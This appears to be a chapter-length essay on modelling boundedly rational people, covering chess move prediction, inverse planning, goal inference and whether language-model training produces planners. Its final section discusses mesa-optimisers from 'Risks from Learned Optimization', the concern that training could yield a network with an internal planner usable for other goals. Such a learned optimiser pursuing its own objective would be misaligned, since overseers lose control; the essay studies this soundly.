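Search improved Allie's forecasts of individual moves only for players rated about 2300 or higher. *Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) studied players at the very top. The Matilda model takes the 16 moves to which a smaller version of Maia-3 assigns the highest probabilities, evaluates each with Stockfish, and adjusts their probabilities with a small extra network. In fast games by players rated above 3000, this raised the share of moves predicted correctly from 60.1 to 66.1 per cent.

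That comparison overstates search's contribution, because Matilda also learned from more games by elite players. Carlson therefore trained two smaller versions on identical data, one with Stockfish's evaluations and one without. He compared their log loss, which is higher when a predictor gives less probability to the move the player made. The evaluations reduced the loss by 2.3 per cent for ratings of 2800 to 2900, by 5.1 per cent for 2900 to 3000, and by 9.6 per cent above 3000. The version without evaluations was only about half a per cent better than Maia-3. Using Leela instead of Stockfish gave similar gains up to 3000 and a smaller gain above it.

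Carlson's results in Go count against the idea that elite chess players match Stockfish's choices because they have memorised computer analysis. Search reduced prediction loss by 1.8 per cent for professional games from 2014 and 2015, before professionals could study with superhuman programs, so those players had apparently worked out the same things for themselves. The reduction was 2.2 per cent for professional games from 2025, while search made almost no difference to predictions of strong amateurs' moves.

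Stockfish examines far more positions than a grandmaster does, and in a different order, so it does not simulate how a grandmaster thinks. It still helps the forecast, because a grandmaster who checks an attractive move often discovers the same flaw in it. A strong search can therefore help to predict people if something else limits it to moves that they would consider. Maia-3's shortlist provides that limit, and even for players rated above 3000 it contained the move played 99.7 per cent of the time.

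### Estimating how far someone searches

A predictor can estimate each person's amount of search from their past moves instead of choosing one amount for everybody. The usual model of imperfect choices adds noise to optimal ones, so the probability of an action is proportional to e<sup>βR</sup>, where R is the action's true value and β measures how reliably the person picks good actions. Under this "Boltzmann" model, serious mistakes are rare, no matter how hard they are to avoid.

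*Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) describes behaviour that the noise model cannot explain. Someone in a maze walks to an orange star rather than a blue one. In another maze, the best route to the orange star is just as long but harder to find, and the person goes to the blue star instead. The noise model predicts no change, because the values of the stars and the lengths of the routes are the same in both mazes, but a model of someone who searches only a few steps ahead predicts the switch.

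Their alternative is to treat the amount of search as an unknown quantity, the latent inference budget. If β now stands for the number of search steps, the probability of action a in situation s is

P(a | s) = Σ<sub>β</sub> p(β) × π(a | s, β)

where p(β) is how often the person uses budget β, and π(a | s, β) is the probability of choosing a after that much search. The predictor runs the search with every possible budget on positions the person has already faced, then finds the mixture of budgets that makes the person's actual choices most probable.

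Suppose players fall into a certain kind of trap 80 per cent of the time after a short search and 20 per cent of the time after a long one. A player who falls into 3 out of 10 such traps fits a model in which one-sixth of searches are short and five-sixths are long, because 1/6 × 0.8 + 5/6 × 0.2 = 0.3. The predictor can reuse these proportions for a different problem. If players make a mistake there 90 per cent of the time after a short search and 30 per cent after a long one, the forecast chance of a mistake is 1/6 × 0.9 + 5/6 × 0.3, or 40 per cent.

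Many search methods improve their answer step by step and can stop at any point. A 100-step search of this kind produces the results of every shorter search along the way, so the predictor needs to run it only once to try every budget up to 100 steps.

The researchers first tested the method on five simulated agents that looked between 1 and 20 steps ahead in a maze. It recovered their budgets almost perfectly and predicted 44 per cent of their actions, compared with 20 per cent for the noise model. But the agents planned exactly as the method assumes, so the result shows only that the estimation works when that assumption is true.

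In human chess, a harder test, a network that imitated players without search matched 42.06 per cent of their moves, and adding a fixed search of 100 steps raised this to 43.64 per cent. Estimating the search budget instead of fixing it raised the match to 44.17 per cent at best, so most of the gain came from adding search. The researchers estimated budgets for groups of players, not individuals, and their networks were much smaller than Maia-3. The estimated budgets were still plausible, since they were larger for stronger players, for people facing stronger opponents, and for games that allowed more time.

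In a second experiment with human data, one player described a colour so that another could pick it out from three. According to the method, the weakest pairs described colours literally, while better pairs sometimes considered how the listener would understand the words. But the method predicted the intended colour about as accurately as the noise model, at 84.0 against 83.9 per cent when the researchers grouped players by skill. We can therefore learn about people from their budgets even when this doesn't make forecasts noticeably more accurate.

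### Partners who don't do their part

A chess program that overestimates its opponent seldom does worse as a result, because the opponent's mistakes can only help it. But when two players share a reward, a mistake by either hurts both. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah et al., 2019) illustrates this with two small games. In the competitive game, a program that assumes a person will play perfectly expects 3 points and gets 7 when the person makes a mistake. In the cooperative game, it expects 8 and gets 1, the worst possible result.

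The researchers then tested programs in a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*, in which two cooks share a kitchen and earn points by making and serving onion soup. Some programs learned by playing with copies of themselves, others by playing with a population of similar programs, and a third kind by playing with a simple imitation of a human player. The researchers had recorded about 16 games between people in each kitchen. They built the imitation from some of these games and used the rest to build a separate simulated human for testing.

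Sixty people each played with one of these programs in five kitchens. The programs that had trained with the imitation human scored significantly better overall than the other two kinds, although in two kitchens they only matched the better of those two. In one kitchen, the self-trained program used only the top pot, and it would wait for the person to serve the soup from that pot while the person was busy filling the bottom one.

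These programs acted as if their partners would behave like them, which did not necessarily mean optimally. Carroll and colleagues also built a planner that computed a near-optimal plan for both cooks and assumed the other cook would follow it. The planner did well with a copy of itself and far worse with a simulated human, partly because the simulated human moved more slowly than the plan required. They did not test this planner with real people. Replacing the assumption with an exact model of the simulated human improved the results, but with a slightly wrong model the planner sometimes got stuck repeating the same actions.

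Training with the imitation human may have helped only because it was erratic, which would make any program trained with it more flexible. Carroll and colleagues doubted this, since training with a varied population had not solved the problem, but later work gives the idea some support. In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), a program trained to handle many ways of sharing the work played with 25 people in one of the same kitchens. It scored higher on average than an expert human partner, though the difference was barely statistically significant. Training for many kinds of partner may therefore partly make up for not knowing how people behave.

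An accurate model of how people move is also not enough if the predictor assumes the wrong goal. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a person who wants to cook tomato soup in a game that also rewards onion soup. A partner trained with a varied population still added onions, which ruined the soup.

### The same moves by different steps

The imitation human in *Overcooked* and the Maia programs forecast behaviour without any explicit planning. *A Behavior-Based Knowledge Representation Improves Prediction of Players' Moves in Chess* (2025) notes that Maia does not explicitly model the thinking behind human moves. A predictor can therefore match the output of bounded planning without repeating its steps. Something like search may still happen inside the network, but its designers did not have to build in a theory of human planning to get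 accurate forecasts.

For four-in-a-row, the model that van Opheusden and colleagues used to measure how deeply people search predicts moves by simulating that search explicitly. *Learning how Humans Learn to Play Board Games with GPT-4IAR* instead describes a network that predicts the next move from the sequence of earlier ones. The network was more accurate than previous models, and its accuracy improved when given more of the game. As in chess, people's moves seem to depend on more than the current position. The explicit model could be missing long-term habits of play, which psychologists might not have noticed without a better predictor to compare it with.

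The network can predict moves better without being a better account of how people choose them. Testing that requires evidence about what happens before the move. Van Opheusden, Galbiati and colleagues (2021) compared their search model with players' choices, response times and eye movements. However, a network can also learn to predict thinking times directly. Allie's predicted times had a correlation of 0.70 with people's actual times, but its network learned them from clock data and did not have to compute for longer to predict a longer time. Response times are better evidence for a search model if researchers fit the model only to moves and the amount of search then predicts the times.

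The same issue is central to a dispute about Centaur, a language model that Marcel Binz and colleagues presented in 2025. They fitted it to Psych-101, a large collection of results from psychological experiments, and proposed it as a step towards a unified model of human cognition because it can predict behaviour in many tasks. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) replies that Centaur is a step towards a unified model of behaviour, not of cognition, because it proposes no mechanism and the same kind of model could be fitted to behaviour that has nothing to do with human thought. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) adds that a test based only on outputs cannot distinguish a system that thinks from one that doesn't. It argues that Centaur's supporters assume functionalism (roughly, the view that matching what a mind does is enough, however the system works inside) and need to defend it.

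The critics are right that accuracy alone doesn't reveal the mechanism, but this matters much less to someone who only wants a forecast. Centaur could still help psychologists, as the four-in-a-row network does, by showing how much of people's behaviour their own theories fail to predict.

Modelling the steps of a person's search helps forecasting most when the situation is new. Maia needed 12 million games for each skill level, and a new game has no such records. A model of limited search mainly needs the rules and a rough way to value positions. In *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, participants watched others play unfamiliar games and predicted their next moves. They gave the moves that players actually made about the same probability as the "Intuitive Gamer" model did, which simulates only a shallow search. This shows that a model of quick, shallow search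 can forecast as well as people when there is little past play to copy, though it doesn't prove that the participants made their forecasts by simulating.

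## Inferring goals from imperfect plans

Nearly every chess player wants to win, so a program can predict chess moves without first inferring the player's goal. In most other situations, a predictor has to infer people's goals from what they have already done. Someone who sees a friend carry a guitar into a music shop might guess that the friend needs money and wants to sell the guitar, or that it needs new strings.

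### Planning in reverse

Inverse planning means inferring an agent's goals from its actions by assuming a model of how it plans. The observer lists some possible goals and gives each goal g a probability P(g). For each one, the observer simulates how an agent with that goal would plan, and so works out P(a | g), the probability that it would take the observed action a. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each goal:

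P(g | a) = P(a | g) × P(g) / Σ<sub>g′</sub> P(a | g′) × P(g′)

Suppose the friend considers the two explanations equally likely. A tenant who needs money might bring the guitar to this shop 30 per cent of the time, and one who needs strings might bring it 10 per cent of the time, since buying strings doesn't require the guitar. The probability that the tenant needs money is then 0.3 × 0.5 / (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5), or 75 per cent. After the tenant's next action, the friend can repeat the calculation, starting from 75 per cent. Machine-learning researchers call the task of inferring goals from actions inverse reinforcement learning, and usually describe the goal as a reward function.

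If the observer assumes that agents always take the best action, a single mistake rules out the true goal, because P(a | g) is then zero. Most researchers therefore use the Boltzmann or "noisy-optimal" model here too, since it gives every action some chance:

P(a | s, g) = e<sup>βQ(s, a, g)</sup> / Σ<sub>a′</sub> e<sup>βQ(s, a′, g)</sup>

Q(s, a, g) is the value, for an agent with goal g, of taking action a in situation s and acting optimally from then on. Fisac, Liu and colleagues (2018) call β the rationality coefficient in *Generating Plans that Predict Themselves*. When β is 0, the agent chooses at random, and as β grows, the agent comes closer to always choosing the best action. If two actions are worth 6 and 2, the agent takes the better one 50 per cent of the time when β is 0, 73 per cent when it is 0.25, and 98 per cent when it is 1.

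This model can work well when planning is easy. Fisac and colleagues used a version of it to calculate how easily people would guess the order in which a robot would visit five or six targets. The calculated probabilities correlated at 0.87 with how often people guessed correctly. But the noise affects only which action the agent takes. Q still assumes optimal behaviour afterwards, so the model describes an agent that plans perfectly but sometimes fails to take the best action.

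### A large reward three steps away

A player in a computer game stands at a fork and can take only one path. The left path has 2 coins at the second step. The right path has nothing until the third step, where there is a rare card. An observer wants to know whether the player collects such cards. The card is worth 6 coins to a collector and nothing to anyone else. The observer starts out thinking the player is equally likely to be a collector or not, and then sees the player go left.

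The observer's conclusion should depend on how the player plans. A player who looks only two steps ahead sees 2 coins on the left and nothing on the right, and will tend to go left whether or not they want the card. The table compares four observers, the last three of which assume the same noise level (β = 1).

| Observer assumes that the player | Chance that a collector goes left | Chance that a non-collector goes left | Inferred chance that the player is a collector |
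|---|---|---|---|
| plans optimally | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| plans optimally, with noise | 2% | 88% | 2% |
| looks two steps ahead | 88% | 88% | 50% |
| is equally likely to look two or three steps ahead | 45% | 88% | 34% |

If the player looks only two steps ahead, the first two observers have mistaken a planning limit for a lack of desire. More evidence of the same kind makes their error worse. If the player goes left three times in a row, the noisy-optimal observer puts the chance of a collector at about 1 in 117,000. The last observer, who assumes each player has a fixed search depth, still puts it at about a third.

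The third observer would learn more if the game moved the card to the second step. A collector who looks two steps ahead would then go right 98 per cent of the time, and a non-collector only 12 per cent, so seeing the player go right would raise the observer's estimate from 50 to 89 per cent.

### Observers that allow for limited search

*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes an observer program that models agents as searching a little, acting, and then searching again. Each search has a random budget, which limits how many situations the agent may examine, and medium budgets are the most likely. The agent searches from its current situation and favours situations with a low estimated total cost f, which is the cost of getting there plus a rough guess of the distance left to the goal. It examines a situation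 with a probability proportional to e<sup>−f/γ</sup>, where a larger γ makes the search more random. This is the same kind of noise as in the Boltzmann model, but it affects the agent's planning instead of its actions. When the budget runs out, the agent follows its partial plan, and it searches again when the plan ends or something unexpected happens.

The observing program keeps many guesses, each consisting of a goal and a partial plan. It gives more weight to guesses that fit what the agent does, and extends a plan only when the agent has reached the end of it. A noisy-optimal observer has to compute the best actions for every possible goal in advance. In one set of mazes, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' program averaged 0.86 seconds per observed step, compared with 154 seconds for a standard noisy-optimal program that did no better than chance.

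The mazes contained three coloured gems, some behind locked doors, and keys that worked only once. Eight people watched ten recorded routes, six of them inefficient or unsuccessful, and judged every six steps which gem the agent wanted. The search-based program's answers had a correlation of 0.89 with theirs, compared with 0.51 for a noisy-optimal program, even though the latter could use the complete routes in advance. In one route, the agent picked up a key, went on, then turned back for a second key that it needed only for the blue gem. People and the search-based program switched their answers to blue, but the noisy-optimal program kept favouring yellow because it treated the return as a series of random slips.

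Eight participants are too few for firm conclusions. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents Within a Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) followed up with two larger experiments. Its model allows for three kinds of mistake. An agent may plan badly because its search is limited, carry out an action it did not intend, or temporarily confuse its goal with a similar one, as when someone who wants to spell "pear" with lettered blocks builds "paer".

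The experiments used 16 animated routes through the gem mazes and 16 sequences of block moves, some efficient and others containing mistakes. Participants chose the most likely goals at several points and earned more money for better guesses. The full model's inferences correlated with participants' average judgements at 0.87 for the mazes (18 people) and 0.86 for the blocks (27 people).

In one maze, the agent used its only key on the first of two doors in front of the red gem, locking itself out. People concluded at once that it wanted the red gem, although they could see that it would never get there. The noisy-optimal model's estimate shifted towards the yellow gem, the only one the agent could still reach. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues stress that a machine meant to help people must not treat a failed plan as evidence that they never wanted the goal.

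When the only mistakes were unintended actions, the simpler model matched people slightly better than the full model did. It also did well on short-sighted plans in the block task, perhaps because the agent needed only one or two actions to undo them. Allowing for limited search seems to matter most when a mistake is hard or impossible to reverse.

People also have flaws that more search would not fix. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmueller and Goodman, 2016) extended inverse planning to agents with false beliefs and to agents whose preferences shift as a reward gets nearer. Suppose someone divides the value of a reward by one plus the number of days until it arrives. A week before a payment of 6 dollars, they would rather wait an extra day for 10 dollars, because 10/9 is more than 6/8. On the day itself they take the 6 dollars, because 10/2 is less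 than 6. An observer who assumes consistent planning would have to conclude that the person's goal had changed.

### The same behaviour from opposite goals

All these observers assume most of the planner in advance. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that without further assumptions, an observer cannot learn both a person's planner and their goals from behaviour, no matter how many different situations it sees them in.

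They treat a planner p as anything that turns a reward function R into a policy π, so that p(R) = π. The observer knows π completely, including what the person would do in situations that never arise, and has to find p and R. For any reward function at all, some planner produces the observed policy, because a planner can ignore its goal and output π regardless. The player at the fork could therefore be any of the following:

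- a collector who looks two steps ahead
- someone with no goals, whose planner outputs exactly these moves
- someone whose only goal is to make exactly these moves, and who plans perfectly
- someone who hates coins and cards, and always picks the option that looks best to a collector with a short search

The last of these comes from reversing the sign of both the goal and the planner. The reversals cancel out, so the behaviour is the same in every situation. Moving the card to the second step helped the earlier observer only because that observer had already assumed that the player searches forwards and tries to get what they want.

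When two explanations fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function together. The strange explanations are simple by this measure. A program that describes the policy needs only a few more instructions to add that the person has no goals. The reversed explanation is about as long as the original because it needs only two changes of sign.

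A sensible explanation, by contrast, has to specify how strong each of the person's biases is. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of the planner would have to include such differences. This part of Armstrong and Mindermann's argument is a conjecture, because nobody has formally defined a sensible explanation. The conclusion that simplicity cannot reveal the true goal is therefore less certain than the proven result that behaviour alone cannot.

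Their poker example is closer to ordinary life. Alice has a very strong hand and must call or fold, and Bob has been betting confidently. She calls if she wants to win money and judges by the odds. She also calls if she wants to flatter Bob by letting him win and takes his confidence as a sign that he has the one hand that beats hers. Her goals in the two cases are opposites. Someone could tell the cases apart by examining the procedure in her head, but only if they already knew which part of it stood for the cards and which for Bob's manner.

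We already know a good deal about people. We assume that they usually do better than chance at getting what they want, which rules out the player who hates coins. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this. They point out that people often agree about what someone wants and when that person is being irrational, so people must share assumptions that did not come from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann object to leaving such assumptions out, or to expecting a program to discover them from behaviour.

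For some narrow problems, an observer can infer people's goals from imperfect decisions under fairly weak assumptions. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) considers people who make single yes-or-no decisions without knowing all the facts, and whose preferences consist of how they weigh one type of error against the other. An observer can identify those preferences exactly, even if the people do not decide optimally. When people plan over many steps, far more combinations of goals and flaws could explain the same behaviour.

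The result also matters less for predicting what someone will do than for helping them. Two explanations that produce the same policy in every situation give the same forecasts, so a forecaster who knew the whole policy would not need to choose between them. Someone trying to help would still need to choose, because helping the player who hates coins means keeping coins away. Real forecasters have seen only a few situations, though, and explanations that fit those equally well can give different forecasts for the next one.

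### How much a wrong planner distorts the goal

Assumptions about how people plan are only approximately true, so their value depends on how much a small error distorts the inferred goal. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) works out which errors each common model of planning tolerates. An observer who assumes optimal planning has no guarantee of finding the right goal if that assumption is wrong in any way. The Boltzmann model tolerates more error. As long as the person's best action is always their most likely one, an observer using this model will infer a goal with the same optimal policies as the true one, even if the exact probabilities are wrong.

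Limited search breaks this condition. The collector who looks two steps ahead goes left 88 per cent of the time, although going right is better. The guarantee therefore covers people who make occasional slips, but not people who regularly overlook the best option.

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures the error in inferred goals on a scale from 0, where the inferred and true goals rank all policies in the same order, to 1. A wrong value of β causes no error. But if the observer is even slightly wrong about the discount factor or about what the person's actions would lead to, the error can reach about 0.5, which the paper describes as very large. If the person's behaviour differs from the Boltzmann model in other ways, however slightly, the error can come close to 1.

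A tiny mistake about a person's discount factor can matter a lot. Someone with a factor of 0.9 is indifferent to losing 9,000 points now and gaining 10,000 at the next step, because 0.9 × 10,000 is 9,000. An observer who assumes that factor could add this exchange to the person's inferred goal without changing the predicted behaviour. With a factor of 0.91, the exchange is worth 100 points, which may be more than everything the person really cares about. If the exchange were larger, an even smaller mistake would have the same effect.

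These are worst cases, and most people probably have no such exchange among their goals. Skalse and Abate say that ruling out some reward functions in advance could avoid the problem. For instance, if only one event can bring a reward, a wrong discount factor does not change which policies are optimal. The gem mazes are close to this case because the observer knows that the agent wants one of three gems, which may be why inference worked there despite the theorems.

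Even with a short list of goals, assuming the wrong planner can make inference much less accurate. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested their program on a block task with five possible words. Three-quarters of the way through, it ranked the right word first in 87 per cent of cases when the simulated agents matched its model of planning, but in only 43 per cent when they used a cruder estimate of their distance from the goal. With sequences produced by five people, the figure was 73 per cent, and in the gem mazes 79 per cent. The reply to Armstrong and Mindermann is therefore reasonably well supported when the observer knows the few things a person might want. There is much less reason to trust it for open-ended goals, such as what someone wants from a career.

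### What language models assume about people

Language models also have to interpret and predict what people do. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) tested five models from 2024 on both tasks.

The forecasting test used 9,831 choices between two gambles, such as $5 for certain or a 50% chance of $10. At least 15 people had answered each problem. The rational choice was defined as the gamble with the higher expected value. The table gives the correlations when the models reasoned step by step before predicting a person's choice.

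| Source of the answers | Correlation with people's choices | Correlation with the higher expected value |
|---|---|---|
| People | – | 0.48 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 0.64 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4o | 0.61 | 0.94 |

GPT-4o's forecasts of people's choices followed expected value almost perfectly, while the actual choices followed it only loosely. When the model didn't reason step by step, its forecasts were less rational but also less accurate. When Liu and colleagues asked it to predict monkeys' choices instead, its answers came closer to what people had chosen.

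The second task used 47 decisions in which someone chose one group of sweets over others. The models had to rank the decisions by how strongly each suggested that the person liked a particular sweet. Choosing it over two others together, for example, is stronger evidence than taking it when nothing else is on offer. GPT-4o's ranking correlated at 0.97 with people's ranking, which correlated at 0.98 with a rational model that applies Bayes' rule to noisy-optimal choices. People therefore interpret others as more rational than they really are, at least in simple choices, and the models do much the same. As a result, a forecast that assumes too much rationality can seem natural to a human reader even when it is wrong.

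The gambles state both options and all the odds, so they test how people weigh risks rather than how they search. The results therefore do not show whether language models also overestimate how many options people consider or how far ahead they look. Liu and colleagues also did not ask people to forecast the same choices, so it is unclear whether people would have done better than the models.

Much stronger models have since replaced the ones they tested, and the evidence on newer models is mostly indirect. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) gave several families of language models many experiments that psychologists and economists had designed to reveal human biases. More advanced models answered more like people in tasks about preferences, but the advanced large models often gave the rational answer in tasks about beliefs, such as judging probabilities. The study tested the models' own choices,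 not their forecasts of people's choices, and a model that shares some human biases may still fail to predict them in people.

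## What a system trained to predict human text has to compute

A language model first learns by predicting existing text, most of it written by people. The text is divided into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, the model gives a probability to every possible next token. A training program then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the token that came next. It usually does this by gradient descent, which changes each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

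There is a simple argument that a model trained this way needs only bounded planning:

1. The text comes from people who plan within limits.
2. The training score is best when the model matches what people write, mistakes included.
3. Matching a bounded process takes no more planning than the process itself did.
4. Training does not favour a stronger planner than the data need.

If all of this is true, predicting people well is not evidence of optimal planning. That conclusion is probably right for models trained only on text, but the premises need some correction, and the claim about matching a bounded process is false as stated.

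### Text from planners stronger than one person

Some text records the results of better planning than any single person could do. Chess archives contain games between programs such as Stockfish, and financial pages list prices that combine the judgements of thousands of traders. A five-page proof may present what a research group took ten years to find, without the failed attempts.

To predict Stockfish's next move reliably, a model needs some substitute for the millions of positions that Stockfish examines. It may not need to search, since AlphaZero's network learns to imitate the results of AlphaZero's search and can then suggest good moves without searching. But it must be better at chess than the people whose games it was trained on. Market prices are different, because they are hard to predict mainly for someone who lacks the traders' information.

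None of these sources compared every course of action open to it. Stockfish considers only legal moves, and the research group followed a few promising ideas at a time. The text therefore comes from bounded planners, but some of them have much looser limits than one person working for an evening. A model that predicted all of this text well would, in some fields, need to plan better than most individual authors, but that is still far from ideal planning.

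### Why the training score rewards mistakes

The usual training score is log loss. If people continue a text with token x with probability p(x), and the model gives that token probability q(x), the average loss is

L = −Σ<sub>x</sub> p(x) × log q(x)

A model's average loss is lowest when its probabilities, q, match the human frequencies, p. Suppose programmers write a certain line correctly 70 per cent of the time and make one particular mistake 30 per cent of the time. A model that assigns these probabilities has an average loss of 0.61. A model that assigns 99 per cent to the correct line and 1 per cent to the mistake has an average loss of 1.39, although it would be the better programmer.

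Language models reproduce human mistakes. *LLMs are Bug Replicators* (2025) tested seven models, including GPT-4o, on completing bug-prone code. On average they produced about 151 correct completions and 149 buggy ones, and 44 per cent of the bugs were identical to past bugs in the code.

Models match human writing only roughly, though. *Model See, Model Do?* (2026) checked whether the buggy and corrected versions of pieces of code had appeared in the training data. Only the corrected version had appeared for 14 per cent of the pairs, and only the buggy version for 7 per cent. Models still tended to reproduce bugs more than fixes, whereas a model that copied each version as often as it occurred should have produced more fixes. One possible explanation is that some bugs resemble ways of writing code that are common elsewhere in the training data.

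As with Centaur, a good score doesn't show how the model produces its predictions. A model could work out the correct line first and then estimate how many programmers would miss it. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* compares training with evolution. Evolution selected people for survival and reproduction, but someone doing a sum is thinking about numbers. The essay also describes research by the AI company Anthropic on how its model Claude predicts line breaks. Claude represents its position in the line as a point on a curve in six dimensions, and in effect rotates such curves to compare the position with the length of the line. Nobody could have inferred this method from the training score, so the score can't show whether a model plans or merely associates words.

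Matching people can even produce better results than people usually get, if the text states the outcome first. Suppose a collection of chess games names the winner before listing the moves. In a certain position, people play move A 80 per cent of the time and win 40 per cent of those games. They play move B 20 per cent of the time and win 90 per cent. Among the games they won, the share with move B is

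0.2 × 0.9 / (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 36 per cent

If "White wins" appears at the top of the page, a perfect predictor will therefore give move B a probability of 36 per cent instead of 20. If White's move is chosen with the predictor's new probabilities and people play the rest of the game as before, White's chance of winning rises from 50 to 58 per cent. To calculate these probabilities, the predictor needs to estimate each move's value, measured by how often people go on to win after playing it. This can differ from the move's value under perfect play.

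### When predicting is harder than writing

The main objection is that predicting a text can be much harder than producing it. The internet may contain a list in which each line gives the product of two prime numbers, followed by the primes. The list's author only had to choose two primes for each line and multiply them. A model has to factorise the product to predict the rest of the line, and nobody knows a fast way to do this on an ordinary computer when the primes are large.

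A detective story has the same structure. The murderer's name appears near the end, and a model can predict it only by drawing the right conclusion from the clues, though the author may have chosen the murderer first and invented the clues afterwards. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) studies what programs with limited computing power can learn from data. It bases an experiment on this example, which comes from the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever.

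The researchers generated rows of 32 cells, each either 0 or 1, and applied a simple rule to each row four times. They then deleted h cells from the original row and trained a network to predict the final row from the remaining cells. The program that generated the data was short and fast, but the computation needed to train the network to the best possible score grew exponentially with h. One would expect this if the network had to test every way of filling the gaps, since there are 8 ways with three cells missing and 1,024 with ten.

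In an easier version, the data were sequences of eight symbols, and the network was given only some of the probabilities that governed which symbol came next. It learned to use these and to estimate the rest from the sequence so far. The program that generated the sequences did no estimation, so a predictor can need abilities that the source of its data lacks.

These are abilities to infer hidden facts. A network that fills in missing cells, or a person who factorises a number, searches for explanations that fit the evidence, whereas a planner searches for actions that serve a goal. The two searches can use similar machinery, so practice at one might help with the other. But a model could be excellent at inferring hidden facts, such as who committed a murder, and still consider few options when planning, such as only four ways to raise 600 dollars.

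Predicting what a planner will do requires both kinds of search. Suppose a diary breaks off on Monday evening, just before the tenant decides how to get the money. A model has to infer what the tenant cares about and how long the tenant will keep thinking. If there are four plausible sets of preferences and five plausible amounts of search, the model may have to simulate 20 combinations, whereas the tenant went through only one. The model may therefore need to do more planning in total than the tenant did, contrary to the third premise. But none of the 20 simulated searches has to include an option that the tenant would never consider. The work grows with the number of unknowns about the tenant, and it doesn't require the model to compare all 300 acquaintances.

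Text can also be harder to predict when the writer had time to revise it. A songwriter may spend an hour on a verse and rewrite the first line to suit the last. A model predicting that first line has to anticipate the revised verse with a fixed amount of computation per token. It might plan the verse quickly or rely on shortcuts learned from other verses. Either way, the best prediction is the verse this songwriter would settle for, which may not be the best possible one.

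The order of a text also affects what a network learns from it. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* also trained networks on chess games written in two orders. In the first, the moves came before the final position, so a network could work out the position by following the moves. In the second, the position came first, and the network had to predict the moves that led to it. The second order was harder to predict, but networks trained on it learned more about the structure of the game. With little computing power the difference disappeared, probably because the networks then learned only surface patterns.

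In the limit, predicting all human text is harder than being human, but we can infer little from this about what a real model will learn. In a version of rock-paper-scissors where a player sees the opponent's move in advance but in encrypted form, perfect play would require breaking the code. A program that wins a third of the time after training on this game has learned nothing useful, however hard the game is in theory. A model with limited computing power does best to learn whatever improves its score most for the computation required. Repeating the steps that lead to a systematic human mistake is often the way to predict it with the least computation, while predicting a random slip would take an enormous amount for almost no gain.

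People are poor at predicting the next token. *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022) found that people did worse on ordinary web text than even small models such as GPT-2-large, which were far behind people at most other tasks. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) points out that a model can predict better than people and still plan badly, and that its advantage may come from having stored more general knowledge. So a high prediction score is weak evidence of good planning and even weaker evidence of optimal planning.

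### Whether a general search is the simplest solution

The remaining premise is that training doesn't produce a stronger planner than the data require. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives the best-known argument against it. The paper defines an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside the system. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but is not an optimiser, because its designer did the searching. Gradient descent is an optimiser because it searches for good weights, and it might produce a network that is also an optimiser, which the paper calls a mesa-optimiser.

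If training favours simple solutions, a network that learns to predict millions of different human plans might come to contain a general planner, because one planner that handles them all might be simpler than a record of each plan. For example, a program that finds a path through any maze is shorter than a list of every turn through one long maze, so training might produce the program even when the data contain only one maze.

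Hubinger and colleagues also give a reason based on variety. Suppose a system faces N kinds of situation, each requiring a different policy. Training can spend a total effort P, measured in bits, where each bit halves the number of policies still in contention. Let x be the number of bits that the system's own search contributes in each situation, and f(x) the training effort needed to build that search. The total for each situation is

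(P − f(x)) / N + x

Suppose training supplies P = 1,000 bits of optimization, and building a search that contributes 10 bits in each kind of situation uses up 200 of them. With ten kinds of situation, each gets 80 + 10 = 90 bits with search, less than the 100 it would get without. With 100 kinds, each gets 8 + 10 = 18 bits with search and only 10 without. Human text covers far more than 100 kinds of situation. Hubinger and colleagues add that people often plan, so a system that models them may learn to plan and could use that ability for other purposes.

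"Risks from Learned Optimization" calls its formula a toy model with many questionable assumptions. The paper also predicts that a preference for short programs would favour mesa-optimisers, while a preference for fast programs would count against them, because a program runs faster when its answers are worked out in advance.

*Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* bases its reply on this point. It uses "search" to mean evaluating several candidates before choosing the best. Short programs are easy to write and check, but the shortest program for a task can be extremely slow. For example, one of the shortest ways to sort a list is to shuffle it at random until it is in order. Gradient descent adjusts the weights of a network whose size and number of computing steps are fixed in advance, so that it performs as well as possible within those limits. A search inside the network would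 use computing power and memory that learned shortcuts might use better. The essay makes an exception for problems with few shortcuts, such as randomly generated mazes.

Another reply is that a standard language model passes each token through a fixed series of layers, each with its own weights. A clean search repeats the same operation many times, so the network would need a copy of that operation in layer after layer. Such a network seems more likely to learn a messy mixture of shortcuts and a little search. Similarly, a chess grandmaster with one second to choose a move relies on judgement shaped by years of careful analysis, with almost no time for new analysis.

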